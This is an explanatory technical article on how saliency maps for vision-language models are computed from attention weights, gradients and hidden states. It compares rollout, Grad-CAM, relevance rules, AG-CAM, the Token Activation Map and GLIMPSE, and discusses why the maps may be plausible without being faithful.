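# Saliency Maps of Vision-Language Models: What Attention and Gradient Maps Show, and Why Their Reading Is Disputed

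## Vision-language models and what a saliency map claims to show

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and returns either text or a score for how well the image and text match. A saliency map is a heat map over the image that scores each region's supposed importance to the model's output. Researchers compute these maps from quantities inside the model, chiefly attention weights and gradients, and offer them as explanations of individual answers, but what the maps show is disputed. In *Decoding the Multimodal Maze*, Kibria, Lafond and Arslan (2025) reviewed work from January 2020 to January 2024 on explaining models that combine several kinds of input. They found that attention-based techniques were the most common and that methods for evaluating explanations were largely unsystematic.

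In *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models*, Dong and Crisan (2025) test ChartGemma, a small model trained on questions about charts, on a bar chart of average internet speeds by country. The question is "What is the average internet speed in Japan?" Japan's bar stands at about 40 megabits per second, and ChartGemma gives an answer close enough to count as correct. Dong and Crisan also compute a heat map for each word of the question, with red for high importance and dark blue for none. The maps highlight the word "Japan" on the axis and Japan's bar.

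When a saliency map shows a red patch on the right bar and the model's answer is also right, the map supports some claims about how the model reached that answer much better than others. Readers will be tempted to conclude that the model found the bar, compared its top with the axis and took the number from there. The map doesn't support each of these claims equally because of how the model gets from the chart to the answer.

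### From the chart to the answer

ChartGemma (Masry, Thakkar and colleagues, 2024) first resizes the chart to 448 by 448 pixels and cuts it into 32 rows of 32 patches, or 1,024 squares of 14 by 14 pixels. An image encoder, a network already trained on pairs of images and texts, turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. The encoder combines information across patches, so each patch's vector also reflects some of its surroundings. An adaptor, which in ChartGemma is a single linear layer, then converts these vectors into image tokens, which have the format that the language model uses for words.

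Meanwhile, a tokenizer splits the question into text tokens, each a word or part of a word. The software joins the patch vectors and text tokens into one sequence, image first, and passes it to the language model, which has no separate components for images. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes a similar design in Qwen2.5-VL, where patch vectors take places in the sequence just as word vectors do.

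The number of image tokens limits how fine a map can be. Some models merge patches before the language model receives them. Qwen3-VL, for example, compresses each two-by-two block of patch vectors into one image token, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Each cell of its attention map therefore covers four patches, and the attention weights cannot show which of the four mattered.

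The language model processes the sequence in successive layers. In each layer, every token takes in information from other tokens through several parallel attention computations, called heads. *Where Vision Becomes Text* (2026) lists 36 layers of 32 heads for the eight-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL. Each of these 1,152 heads could supply a different attention map for the word "Japan".

After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the end of the sequence to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, perhaps "40", appends it to the sequence and runs the model again to get the next one. Even a two-word answer takes several passes, each with its own attention weights, so anyone making a map from the answer has to choose which token to map.

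When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the map can depend heavily on which token it is computed for. Wang, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Look at Where You Think*, studied Qwen3.5-4B, which may produce thousands of tokens before it answers. They selected the attention heads that attend most strongly to the relevant part of an image and compared their attention to that part with their attention to an equally large piece of background. At words that state a visual fact, such as the name of an object, the relevant part received about 75 per cent of the attention given to the two areas. At the final answer token it received 50 per cent, the level expected by chance. A map made from these heads at the answer token would therefore not single out the object, although the heads had attended to it earlier.

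### Hidden states, attention weights and gradients

A token's hidden state is the vector that represents it at a given layer. It starts as the encoding of an image patch or a piece of a word, and each layer updates it with information from other tokens. Halfway through the model, the hidden state at the position of "Japan" may contain information about the height of a bar, and the hidden state at the position of a patch may contain information about other patches. A heat map colours the place in the image where a token came from, on the assumption that the token's hidden state still represents that place.

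An attention weight is the share of a token's reading, in one head of one layer, that goes to another token. Each token *i* has a query vector *q*ᵢ, and each token *j* has a key vector *k*ⱼ and a value vector. The weight from *i* to *j* is

*a*ᵢⱼ = exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ⱼ/√*d* + *M*ᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ₘ/√*d* + *M*ᵢₘ)

where *d* is the length of the query and key vectors and *M* is the mask, which rules out certain pairs of tokens. The weights from one token are never negative and add up to one. The head mixes the value vectors in these proportions and passes the mixture on to token *i*. In the jargon, *i* "attends to" *j*; the phrase implies no awareness.

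If "Japan" has a weight of 0.3 on some patch, that patch's value vector makes up three tenths of the mixture. The vector could still carry almost no information, and later layers could leave it unused. The weights are also relative, so a patch can lose weight merely because some text token gained it.

A gradient measures how much a chosen output would change relative to a very small change in some internal or input value. Suppose the output is the score for the token "40", and raising one attention weight by 0.001 raises that score by 0.002. The gradient is then 2. A negative gradient would mean that more attention to the patch lowers the score. Unlike attention weights alone, gradients tie a map to a particular output. The attention weight from "Japan" to a patch stays the same whether one asks why the model wrote "40" or why it did not write "60". But a gradient holds only for tiny changes,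 so it may badly predict the effect of a large one, such as blotting out a whole bar.

### What each token can attend to

The mask *M* determines which tokens each token can attend to. A causal mask limits each token to itself and the tokens before it. *M*ᵢⱼ is zero when *j* is *i* or comes before it, and minus infinity otherwise, which makes the attention weight for those later tokens exactly zero. Pei, Huang and colleagues (2025) confirm in *Rethinking Causal Mask Attention for Vision-Language Inference* that LLaVA uses a causal mask. LLaVA is the open-source assistant that Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning*.

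In the question about Japan, the country's name comes at the end, so in LLaVA the tokens for "average" and "internet" cannot attend to it, and naming Japan cannot make them attend more to its bar. Image tokens at the front of the sequence cannot attend to the question after them either, so their hidden states are the same whatever the user asks. During training, Liu and colleagues sometimes placed the image after the first question. In that order, the question's tokens cannot attend to the image, and only later tokens can yield an attention map over it.

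PaliGemma, the model on which ChartGemma builds, uses a different mask. It allows attention across the whole input, both image and question, and applies the causal restriction only to the answer (Beyer, Steiner et al., 2024). Image tokens can therefore attend to the question, and the token for a bar may already hold information about what the user wants to know. Within the question, "average" can attend to "Japan". A map for the word "average" thus means something different in ChartGemma than in LLaVA, even over the same chart.

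The causal mask affects a model's scores as well as its maps. When Pei and colleagues let image tokens attend to later text in models trained with a causal mask, the score on TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in photographs, rose from 32.0 to 38.5. On a similar test with other images, it rose only from 22.5 to 23.0.

### Three designs and what they offer a map

LLaVA, PaliGemma and the Qwen-VL models all place image tokens and text tokens in one sequence. *CASA* (Böhle, Royer et al., 2025) notes that this design now dominates. Most of the dispute over saliency maps concerns models of this kind, and the disputed maps draw on the attention from text tokens to image tokens in each layer.

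Some recent models have attention weights in only some of their layers. Qwen3.5 has three linear-attention layers for every layer of full attention, according to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026). A linear-attention layer compresses everything so far into a memory of fixed size and, as *TokenGate* (2026) points out, has no attention weights. In Qwen3.5-4B, only eight layers, with 16 heads each, can supply an attention map. Image information also travels through the other 24 layers, and an attention map leaves out that route. *Just MLPs* (2026) reports an experiment that blocked the two routes separately. In one condition, the linear layers could not write image information into their memory. In the other, text tokens could not attend to image tokens in the full-attention layers. The model's dependence on visual information varied strongly from layer to layer.

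The second design keeps the image out of the text sequence. Separate cross-attention layers let text tokens attend to image tokens, while the ordinary layers handle only text. Flamingo, an early large vision-language model, made this design popular. In a plain cross-attention layer, the weights over the image always add up to one, even for a word that doesn't depend on the image, so a map of these weights doesn't show how much the image contributed overall. Böhle and colleagues explain that the image tokens usually stay as the encoder produced them, with no updates from layer to layer. This makes it safer to equate a token with its place in the image than it is in a joined sequence.

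Paired encoders such as CLIP score how well an image matches a caption and produce no text. One encoder turns the image into a vector, another does the same for the caption, and the score is the dot product of the two. CLIP's developers trained it on 400 million image-text pairs (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). Because no word attends to an image patch, a saliency map has to come from attention inside the image encoder or from the gradient of the score. In *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024) object that a map over the image alone is incomplete, since every part of the score is a product of something in the image and something in the caption. Such a map can divide the score among image regions but cannot show which phrase matched which region. Their method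 scores pairs of image patches and text tokens.

### Faithful maps and plausible maps

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper about language models, separates two qualities of explanations that are easy to confuse. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output. A saliency map is therefore plausible to the extent that its coloured regions match what a person would expect or has marked as relevant, and faithful to the extent that they match what the output depended on.

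Suppose a model has learned from text that Japan's average internet speed is about 40 megabits per second and would give that answer for any chart with "Japan" on it. A map that colours Japan's bar is plausible but unfaithful, because changing the bar's height wouldn't change the answer. Suppose another model answers "40" whenever a certain publisher's logo appears in the corner, because that was usually the answer for charts with that logo in its training data. A map that colours the logo looks like a malfunction to the viewer, but it is faithful because the logo determines the answer.

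The study of the Japan chart includes a case similar to the first of these invented ones. LLaVA's map also marks the word "Japan", but no bar stands out and the answer is wrong. Dong and Crisan suggest that LLaVA answered from what it had learned in training and not from the chart. They did not test this by altering the chart, so it remains their interpretation of the map.

### Where the model read, what the answer depended on, how it reasoned

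The modest claim is that, at a given token, a particular head in a particular layer attended to certain image patches. An attention map shows this almost by definition. A gradient-weighted map multiplies the attention weights by their gradients, so it also reflects how sensitive the model's output is to those weights.

To say that a model's answer depends on an image region means that the answer would have been different if the region had been different. Testing this requires changing the image or the model and comparing the outputs. Wang and colleagues did both with Qwen3.5-4B. Masking the part of the image that held the evidence lowered accuracy by 22.1 percentage points more than masking an equally large area elsewhere. Switching off the four heads that attended most strongly to such evidence lowered it by 13.2 points more than switching off four random heads in the same layers. Wang and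 colleagues used attention weights to choose the heads, but the evidence for dependence is the drop in accuracy. Both figures are averages over many questions, so they don't establish that the map is correct for any single question.

The viewer of the Japan chart, however, wanted to conclude that the model reasoned by locating the bar, following its top across to the axis and reading off the value. The model could have depended on the bar and still have estimated its height from neighbouring bars, or combined a rough impression of it with a remembered figure for Japan. A heat map gives each region a single score, which does not show what the model computed from that region or in what order. The bar could still have come out red if the model had misjudged its height by one gridline and answered wrongly.

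## How the maps are computed from attention and gradients

Researchers calculate a heat map's score for each image region in several ways. Some methods use attention weights alone, others multiply those weights by gradients, and the Token Activation Map uses neither. Every method leaves out part of what happened inside the model, so two correctly computed maps of the same answer can highlight different regions.

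### The raw attention map

To make a raw attention map, the analyst picks a layer, a head and a text token, say "Japan". The analyst keeps the weights from "Japan" to the image tokens, arranges them in the grid of the patches (32 by 32 in ChartGemma), enlarges the grid to the size of the image and colours it. To cover all *H* heads of a layer, the analyst can take their mean, so that patch *j* gets the score

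*m*ⱼ = (1/*H*) Σₕ *a*ʰᵢⱼ

where *a*ʰᵢⱼ is the weight from text token *i* to patch *j* in head *h*.

Getting the attention weights can take extra work. FlashAttention, a fast implementation of attention, mixes the value vectors without returning the weights. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) had to rewrite the attention code before they could draw maps from it in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*.

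The map leaves out the weights on text tokens. If the colours run from the lowest to the highest score within each map, a word with 2 per cent of its attention on the image can produce as vivid a map as a word with 90 per cent. The map also leaves out the value vectors and how later layers use them.

Because hidden states mix information from different positions, it is also hard to match an attention weight in a deep layer to one spot in the image. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, measured a similar problem in text. They trained a small six-layer transformer to predict whether a missing verb was singular or plural. To estimate each word's importance, they replaced it with an unknown-word marker and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The rank correlation between these importance estimates and the attention weights was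 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third, and 0.29 in the last.

### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema's remedy, attention rollout, traces the weights back through all layers to the input. It starts from the fact that a layer doesn't replace a token's hidden state. It adds the attention mixture to the state that was already there, through what is called a skip connection. If *V* stands for all the hidden states and *W* for the layer's attention weights, averaged over heads, the result is roughly *V* + *WV*, or (*W* + *I*)*V*, where *I* is the identity matrix. Each row of *W* + *I* adds up to two, so Abnar and Zuidema halve it:

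*A* = 0.5*W* + 0.5*I*

They then multiply these matrices from the first layer to the last:

*R*ₗ = *A*ₗ*R*ₗ₋₁, with *R*₀ = *I*

Row *i* of the final matrix gives each input token's estimated share in token *i*.

A small example has two image patches, one question token and two layers. In layer 1, patch 2 gives 0.9 of its attention to patch 1 and 0.1 to itself, while the other tokens attend only to themselves. In layer 2, the question token gives 0.8 of its attention to patch 2 and 0.2 to itself. A raw attention map of layer 2 highlights only patch 2. In rollout, patch 2 after layer 1 consists of 0.45 patch 1 and 0.55 patch 2, and the question token takes 0.4 of that mixture, which gives scores of 0.18 for patch 1 and 0.22 for patch 2. Patch 1 gets its score through patch 2, although the question token never attended to patch 1 directly.

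Rollout relies on strong assumptions. It always credits half of a token's new state to its old one, whether the attention mixture was large or negligible. It assumes that information passes along in fixed proportions, and it ignores the feed-forward parts of each layer, which transform every hidden state separately. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses "influence" and "information flow" only for what the rollout matrices encode, and does not equate that with how the hidden states actually evolve.

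In the verb experiment, rollout reached a correlation of 0.71 at the last layer, against 0.29 for raw attention. On a larger model that Abnar and Zuidema tested for sentiment classification, the gain was small, with correlations with input gradients of 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention. They also proposed attention flow, which treats the attention weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the maximum flow from each input token. Its running time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, so it is too slow for a chart with 1,024 image tokens.

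Rollout does not use the model's output. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) points out that rollout gives the same result for a given input whichever class one wants to explain. Rollout also does not distinguish tokens that support the decision from tokens that count against it. For the Japan chart, rollout over the image and question would give the same map for "40" as for "60".

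Rollout has a further problem in models that generate text, which use a causal mask. Abnar and Zuidema worked without one and warned that it would bias rollout towards early tokens, because more positions can attend to them. When *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to a generative vision-language model, large artefacts appeared instead at the last two image patches, perhaps also because of the mask. Li and colleagues later tested how well maps from different methods overlapped with objects that people had outlined, using Qwen2-VL-2B. Rollout scored 5.7 per cent and raw attention 8.2 per cent. This overlap measures only plausibility, but the result gives no reason to expect rollout's advantage in the verb experiment to hold in vision-language models.

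### Grad-CAM and why transformers needed a different version

Grad-CAM ties the map to a chosen output. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed it for convolutional networks, an older type of image model. Such a network represents the image as a stack of feature maps, grids of numbers that each record how strongly some visual pattern occurs at each place. The analyst chooses a score *y*, such as the score for "cat", and computes its gradient with respect to every cell of every feature map in the last convolutional layer. Averaging the gradients over the *Z* cells of feature map *A*ᵏ gives that map a single weight:

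αₖ = (1/*Z*) Σᵢⱼ ∂*y*/∂*A*ᵏᵢⱼ

The heat map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero:

*L* = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ*A*ᵏ)

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Selvaraju and colleagues used it because they wanted only features that raise the score, and without it their maps sometimes highlighted more than the class in question. They chose the last convolutional layer because its features represent whole object parts but still keep their positions. The score *y* can be any output with a gradient, including the score for a class, a word in a caption or the answer to a question.

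This method fails at the last layer of a transformer. A transformer image classifier adds a classification token to the sequence and computes the class scores from that token's final state alone. The final states of the patches don't affect the output, so their gradients are all zero. A text generator has the same problem, because the score of the next token depends only on the final state at the last position.

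Chefer and colleagues therefore moved Grad-CAM one step back, to the attention weights of the last layer. Each head's row of weights from the classification token takes the place of a feature map. Averaging the gradients over the patches gives each head one weight, and the map is

*L*ⱼ = ReLU(Σₕ αₕ*a*ʰⱼ), with αₕ = (1/*N*) Σⱼ ∂*y*/∂*a*ʰⱼ

for *N* patches. They called this the best way they had found to apply Grad-CAM, and did not think much of the results. It was the only existing method in their comparison that drew different maps for two objects in the same image, but the maps were not convincing. The averaging loses detail. If more attention to one patch would raise the score and more attention to another would lower it, the head still gets one weight for both.

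"Grad-CAM" now refers to several calculations. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) describes versions for models in which words attend to image patches through cross-attention. One version uses the attention from the chosen word but weights the attention heads by gradients at the classification token. A map labeled "Grad-CAM for the word 'dog'" may therefore combine attention from "dog" with gradients at the classification token.

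### Relevance rules for two modalities

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, combined rollout's tracing through the layers with gradients. For each layer, they multiply every attention weight by its gradient, set negative products to zero and average over the heads:

*G* = (1/*H*) Σₕ ReLU(∇*A*ₕ ⊙ *A*ₕ)

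Here ∇*A*ₕ contains the gradients of the chosen output with respect to the attention weights in head *h*, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Each weight is multiplied by its own gradient, whereas the transformer version of Grad-CAM uses one average gradient for the whole head.

In models like LLaVA and PaliGemma, where image and text share one sequence, a single relevance matrix *R* is enough. It starts as the identity matrix, since before the first layer each token contains only itself. At every layer the rule is

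*R* ← *R* + *GR*

After two layers this gives *R* = *I* + *G*₁ + *G*₂ + *G*₂*G*₁, where *G*₁ and *G*₂ represent direct attention in each layer and *G*₂*G*₁ represents indirect routes, such as a question token attending to patch 2 after patch 2 has attended to patch 1. To get the heat map, the analyst takes the row of *R* for the token that produces the output and keeps its entries for image tokens.

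Models that keep image and text apart need four matrices. *R*ᵗᵗ records the relevance of text tokens to text tokens and *R*ⁱⁱ that of image tokens to image tokens. Both start as identity matrices. *R*ᵗⁱ records the relevance of image tokens to text tokens and *R*ⁱᵗ the reverse. These two start at zero, because neither modality has yet received anything from the other. When text tokens attend to one another, the updates are

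*R*ᵗᵗ ← *R*ᵗᵗ + *GR*ᵗᵗ
*R*ᵗⁱ ← *R*ᵗⁱ + *GR*ᵗⁱ

The update of *R*ᵗⁱ is there because text tokens that have already taken in image content pass it on to each other. When text tokens attend to the image through cross-attention, the updates are

*R*ᵗⁱ ← *R*ᵗⁱ + (*N*ᵗᵗ)ᵀ*GN*ⁱⁱ
*R*ᵗᵗ ← *R*ᵗᵗ + *GR*ⁱᵗ

The matrices *N* are rescaled copies of *R*ᵗᵗ and *R*ⁱⁱ. Multiplying by gradients usually makes the accumulated entries small, so without rescaling the 1s on the diagonal would outweigh them. Chefer and colleagues subtract the identity matrix, divide each row of the result by its sum and add the identity back, so that what a token took in from its own modality counts as much as what it started with. The same rules apply with image and text exchanged. In a model such as Flamingo, where the text attends to the image but the image never attends to the text, *R*ⁱᵗ stays at zero and the last update changes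 nothing.

Unlike rollout, the rules give different maps for different outputs. But they discard every negative product, so a patch that lowers the score looks the same as a patch with no effect. The value vectors and feed-forward parts affect the maps only through the gradients. In their 2020 method, Chefer and colleagues used a quantity that took more work to compute than the attention weight. They obtained this quantity by distributing the output score backwards through every operation of the network. They dropped it in 2021 after finding that an image classifier gave almost the same test results without it.

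### AG-CAM, from image classes to question words

Attention-guided class activation mapping, or AG-CAM, also multiplies attention by gradients, but it adds the layers up instead of tracing routes through them. Leem and Seo (2024), in *Attention Guided CAM*, developed it for image classifiers. For class *c*, they compute

*L*ᶜ = Σₖ Σₕ *F*ₕᵏ ⊙ ReLU(αₕᵏ)

over all layers *k* and heads *h*. *F*ₕᵏ is the classification token's attention to the patches, and αₕᵏ holds the gradients of the class score. In computing these gradients, Leem and Seo follow the skip connections from layer to layer and leave out the effect that a change in one layer has through the attention of later layers.

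Leem and Seo also replaced the softmax in *F*. The softmax turns a head's raw scores into weights that add up to one, and it exaggerates differences between large values. They found that this produced isolated peaks, often in an even part of the background. They instead applied a sigmoid, which converts each raw score separately to a value between zero and one. Raw scores of 4, 2 and 2 become 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11 under the softmax, but 0.98, 0.88 and 0.88 under the sigmoid. They used the sigmoid only to calculate the map, and the model itself still runs with the softmax.

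Dong and Crisan adapted the method to questions about charts. The map for question token *q* is

*L*_q = Σₖ Σₕ *F*ₕ,_qᵏ ⊙ ReLU(∂*y*/∂*F*ₕ,_qᵏ)

where *k* runs over the layers that the analyst selects. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on the image and question, and store the attention weights *F*.
2. Compute a single number *y* from the model's output scores, and its gradient with respect to every attention weight.
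3. In each selected layer and each head, set negative gradients to zero and multiply the rest by the attention weights.
4. Add up the heads, take the row for token *q* and add up the selected layers.
5. Keep the entries for image tokens, rescale them, arrange them in the patch grid and lay them over the chart.

Dong and Crisan's method differs from Leem and Seo's original more than the formulas show. Leem and Seo compute one map per class, from the classification token, whereas Dong and Crisan compute one for every word of the question and every range of layers. Dong and Crisan take the gradients from an ordinary backward pass, which includes effects through later attention. They mostly use the softmax because the sigmoid added noise on charts, although the sigmoid worked well on a photograph of a tiger. They also tried multiplying the layers, as in rollout, but preferred the sum because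 it captured more of what interested them.

Because AG-CAM uses a sum, the attention part of its calculation omits the indirect routes that Chefer and colleagues track. If "Japan" attends to a patch that earlier received information about the height of a bar elsewhere in the image, AG-CAM highlights the patch and not the bar.

### What AG-CAM's gradient refers to

Leem and Seo could differentiate the score of one class. A chart question has no such score, so Dong and Crisan treat every position in the input as a separate prediction. At position *s*, the model computes a logit *z*ₛᵥ for every item *v* in its vocabulary, meaning a score before conversion into a probability. They take the highest logit at each position and add these up:

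*y* = Σₛ maxᵥ *z*ₛᵥ

This target sums scores across all positions, including every image token and every word of the question, but only the logits at the last position determine the first token of the answer. In ChartGemma, the image takes up 1,024 positions, so the answer contributes one of more than a thousand terms. The other terms are scores for tokens that never appear in the response.

The gradient of this sum can hide a patch that supported the answer or highlight one that did not. Suppose each unit of added attention to Japan's bar would raise the logit of "40" at the last position by 0.2 and lower the highest logits at other positions by 0.3 in total. The gradient is then −0.1, the ReLU sets it to zero, and the bar stays blue even though attention to it supported the answer. A patch can also turn red because it raises the highest logits at other positions, even if it has no effect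 on the logit of "40". And a large gradient need not mean that the patch favoured one answer over another, because adding the same amount to every logit at a position raises *y* without changing which token has the highest logit there.

The attention mask determines which terms contribute to the gradient. In LLaVA, attention from "Japan" can affect only "Japan" itself and the tokens after it, so when the image comes first, the terms for image positions are zero. In ChartGemma, a change at "Japan" can affect all 1,024 image tokens through later layers. Dong and Crisan are therefore comparing maps whose gradients are based on different sets of predictions.

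In the last layer, the map for "Japan" is unrelated to the answer. No later layer can carry information from "Japan" to the last position, so the gradient reflects only the highest logit at the position of "Japan". If Dong and Crisan had differentiated only the answer's logit, this map would have been zero everywhere. They instead differentiated the sum of the highest logits at all positions, which produces a map for every question word in every layer, but how much of a map concerns the answer varies by layer. A red bar in the map for "Japan" means that "Japan" attended to the bar and that slightly more of this attention would have increased the sum.

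Other methods use the logits of the tokens the model generates. *DEX-AR* (2026) describes a baseline that, each time the model generates a token, takes the attention from the last position and differentiates that token's logit. It computes this logit separately for each layer from the hidden state at that layer, so the gradient captures the layer's direct contribution but misses its effects through later layers. It then sums the maps over the layers and all generated tokens. To find out why ChartGemma wrote "40" and not "60", one could differentiate the difference between the two logits.

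### The Token Activation Map

The Token Activation Map of Li and colleagues needs neither attention weights nor gradients. A language model has a weight vector *w* for each item in its vocabulary, and it computes the logit of, say, "fork" as the dot product of that vector with the final hidden state at the last position. Li and colleagues take the same vector and apply it to the final hidden states *f*ⱼ of the image tokens:

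*M*ⱼ = ReLU(*f*ⱼ·*w*)

The map is red where an image token's own state would have scored highly for "fork". Li and colleagues note that Grad-CAM on the final hidden states gives an equivalent result in these models, because the gradient of a logit is proportional to the weight vector.

This projection uses the content of the hidden states, which attention maps leave out, but it does not show how the model reached its answer. An image token may score highly for "fork" even if no later token attended to it. In LLaVA, when the image comes before the question, the image tokens' states are the same for every question, so the projection for "fork" is also the same, whether or not the model writes "fork".

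The method then corrects for overlap between words. Li and colleagues found that words that occur together have similar projections. In a caption that mentions a plate and then a fork, the map for "fork" also had high values where the map for "plate" did. Even "with" and the full stop had strong maps. The method averages the maps of all earlier tokens, giving more weight to those whose hidden states score more highly for the current word. It scales this average to fit the current map as closely as possible, subtracts it from that map and sets negative values to zero. If the map for "fork" is (5, 4, 0) over three patches and the averaged earlier map is (5, 0, 0), the best scale is 1 and the result is (0, 4, 0). A final filter removes isolated specks by comparing each patch with its neighbours.

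Li and colleagues call the subtraction "estimated causal inference", but it changes nothing in the image or the model. In the example, the arithmetic is the same whether the patch that lost its score showed the plate alone or the fork lying on the plate.

On Qwen2-VL-2B and a set of captioned photographs, the full method raised the overlap with outlined objects to 27.4 per cent, from 21.2 per cent for the plain projection. For words such as "the", which name nothing visible, the share of the image correctly left as background rose from 52 to 68 per cent. Li and colleagues say that these figures measure plausibility.

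Liang, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* that each image token includes content from its surroundings, but the projection assigns all of it to one grid cell. An object that straddles several cells can come out in fragments. They run the model on several versions of the image that divide it differently among the tokens, and average the resulting maps. They also subtract a map of earlier tokens, but reverse the weighting, so that earlier tokens count for more when their predictions have less in common with the current one. Together, these changes raised a combined score for overlap and background from 39.1 to 44.5. Two methods that make opposite assumptions about which earlier words interfere have thus improved the same kind of score, which suggests that the score is a poor guide to what the subtraction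 removes.

### One token, three patches, two heads

A small invented example shows how far the methods based on attention can diverge. One text token attends to three patches through two heads of one layer:

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1, attention | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Head 1, gradient | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Head 2, attention | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Head 2, gradient | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

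The mean attention is (0.40, 0.25, 0.35), so a raw attention map highlights patch 1 most. Most of patch 1's share comes from head 1, which places more than half of its attention there. But the gradient for patch 1 in head 1 is only 0.1, so a little more attention to the patch would barely raise the output score, and in head 2 it would lower the score.

AG-CAM sets the gradient of −0.5 to zero and multiplies the other gradients by their attention weights. For the three patches, head 1 gives (0.06, 0.24, 0.02) and head 2 gives (0, 0.02, 0.36). Their sum is (0.06, 0.26, 0.38), so patch 3 scores highest overall, although patch 2 scores highest in head 1 alone.

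Grad-CAM combines the same six pairs of numbers in a different order. It first averages each head's gradients, which gives about 0.37 for head 1 and 0.07 for head 2, and then weights the heads' attention by these averages. The result is (0.23, 0.12, 0.08), so patch 1 again scores highest. This happens because the large gradient at patch 2 raises the weight of all of head 1, and most of head 1's attention goes to patch 1.

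The sigmoid could change the result again. If the raw scores are all high, the sigmoid makes the attention values nearly equal, so the map approaches the sum of the positive gradients alone, (0.1, 0.9, 0.8), and patch 2 scores highest. All of these results are arithmetically correct, but none establishes which patch the answer depended on.

### The choices behind a map

Computing a map from attention and gradients requires at least eight choices, and most of them can change which patch the map highlights.

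| Choice | Options | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Layer range | One layer, several or all | One layer shows what a token attended to at that stage. A sum over many layers can bury it. Dong and Crisan mostly show single layers. |
| Heads | One head, the mean, the sum, or heads weighted by gradients | In the example, using head 1 alone moves the highest AG-CAM score from patch 3 to patch 2. |
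| Text token | A question word, the last input token or a generated token | Each token has its own attention weights. Under a causal mask, early words cannot attend to later ones. |
| Output to differentiate | The answer token's logit, the difference between two logits, or the highest logits at all positions | Only a target limited to the answer gives a gradient that concerns the answer alone. |
| Sign handling | ReLU before adding up the heads, ReLU afterwards, or no ReLU | With products of 0.3 in one head and −0.3 in another, a patch scores 0.3 if the ReLU comes first and zero if it comes afterwards, as in the baseline in *DEX-AR*. |
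| Normalisation | Softmax or sigmoid | The softmax sharpens peaks. The sigmoid brings out middling values and gives the gradients more say. |
| Sum or product over layers | Adding the layers' maps or multiplying their matrices | A sum keeps direct attention in each layer. A matrix product also follows indirect routes through other tokens. |
| Colour scale | Rainbow or a single hue, scaled to each map or shared between maps | If each map has its own scale, its highest score is always red, however small. Dong and Crisan keep the rainbow scale because it is customary, while noting that it is controversial. |

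## The view that well-made maps show what the model relied on

Some researchers accept that the older maps were poor and blame the way they were built. Shen (2025) argues in *GLIMPSE* that raw attention covers only part of the model's computation, that rollout amplifies noise in a deep model, and that gradients fluctuate strongly from layer to layer. Most methods also explain one token at a time, whereas a current model may answer in several sentences and draw on a different part of the image for each. On this view, a map that weights layers, heads and answer tokens properly will show what the model relied on. Supporters add that such maps can pass tests and have practical uses, such as correcting wrong answers.

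### How GLIMPSE weights layers and answer tokens

GLIMPSE starts from the gradient-weighted attention of Chefer and colleagues and replaces their plain averages with weighted ones. A head counts for more if its attention falls where the gradients are positive. The weight of layer ℓ is

α_ℓ = *g*_ℓ*s*_ℓ / Σₖ *g*ₖ*s*ₖ

where *g*_ℓ is the total size of the layer's attention gradients and *s*_ℓ is proportional to exp(0.2ℓ). Because of the exponential term, a layer starts with about 55 times the weight of one that lies 20 layers earlier, before the gradients come into play. Shen's reason is that deeper layers represent meaning, while the early ones mostly add noise.

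The map for a whole answer is a weighted sum of the maps for its tokens. Token *t* gets the weight

β_t = *p*_t*a*_t / Σₖ *p*ₖ*a*ₖ

where *p*_t is the probability that the model gave the token and *a*_t is the average relevance of the question's words to it. If "mustard" has a probability of 0.9 and a relevance of 0.4, and "jar" has 0.5 and 0.2, their weights are 0.78 and 0.22.

This weighting can hide errors. In one of Shen's examples, a model describing the food in some dishes mentions noodles that aren't there, and the map for "noodles" still highlights a region of the image. The model gave the word a low probability, so the word's map contributes little to the overall map. Shen counts this as an advantage because weak evidence doesn't blur the overall map. But someone who looks only at that map is less likely to notice the mistake.

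### GLIMPSE's scores

Shen tested GLIMPSE on the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL. The first test compared GLIMPSE's maps with human attention maps from the VQA-HAT dataset. Das, Agrawal and colleagues built that dataset for *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (2016) by showing people blurred images and letting them sharpen the regions they needed to answer a question. The attention of models at that time did not seem to match people's. Shen used only open-ended questions for which at least three people had produced maps, and averaged the maps for each question.

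The second test removes the highest-scoring patches step by step and tracks the model's confidence in its original answer. Shen scales this confidence so that it is 1 for the full image and 0 for a blurred one. If the map is good, confidence should fall quickly. The insertion test instead restores patches to a blurred image, and confidence should rise quickly if the map is good.

| Map | Human attention: peak score | Human attention: rank correlation | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
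|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, mean of all layers | 0.485 | 0.015 | 0.723 | 0.249 |
| Rollout | −0.082 | −0.010 | 0.901 | 0.133 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.267 | 0.020 | 0.782 | 0.251 |
| Chefer and colleagues' rules, all layers | −0.205 | −0.153 | 0.896 | 0.194 |
| Chefer and colleagues' rules, last 12 layers | 0.591 | 0.171 | 0.719 | 0.321 |
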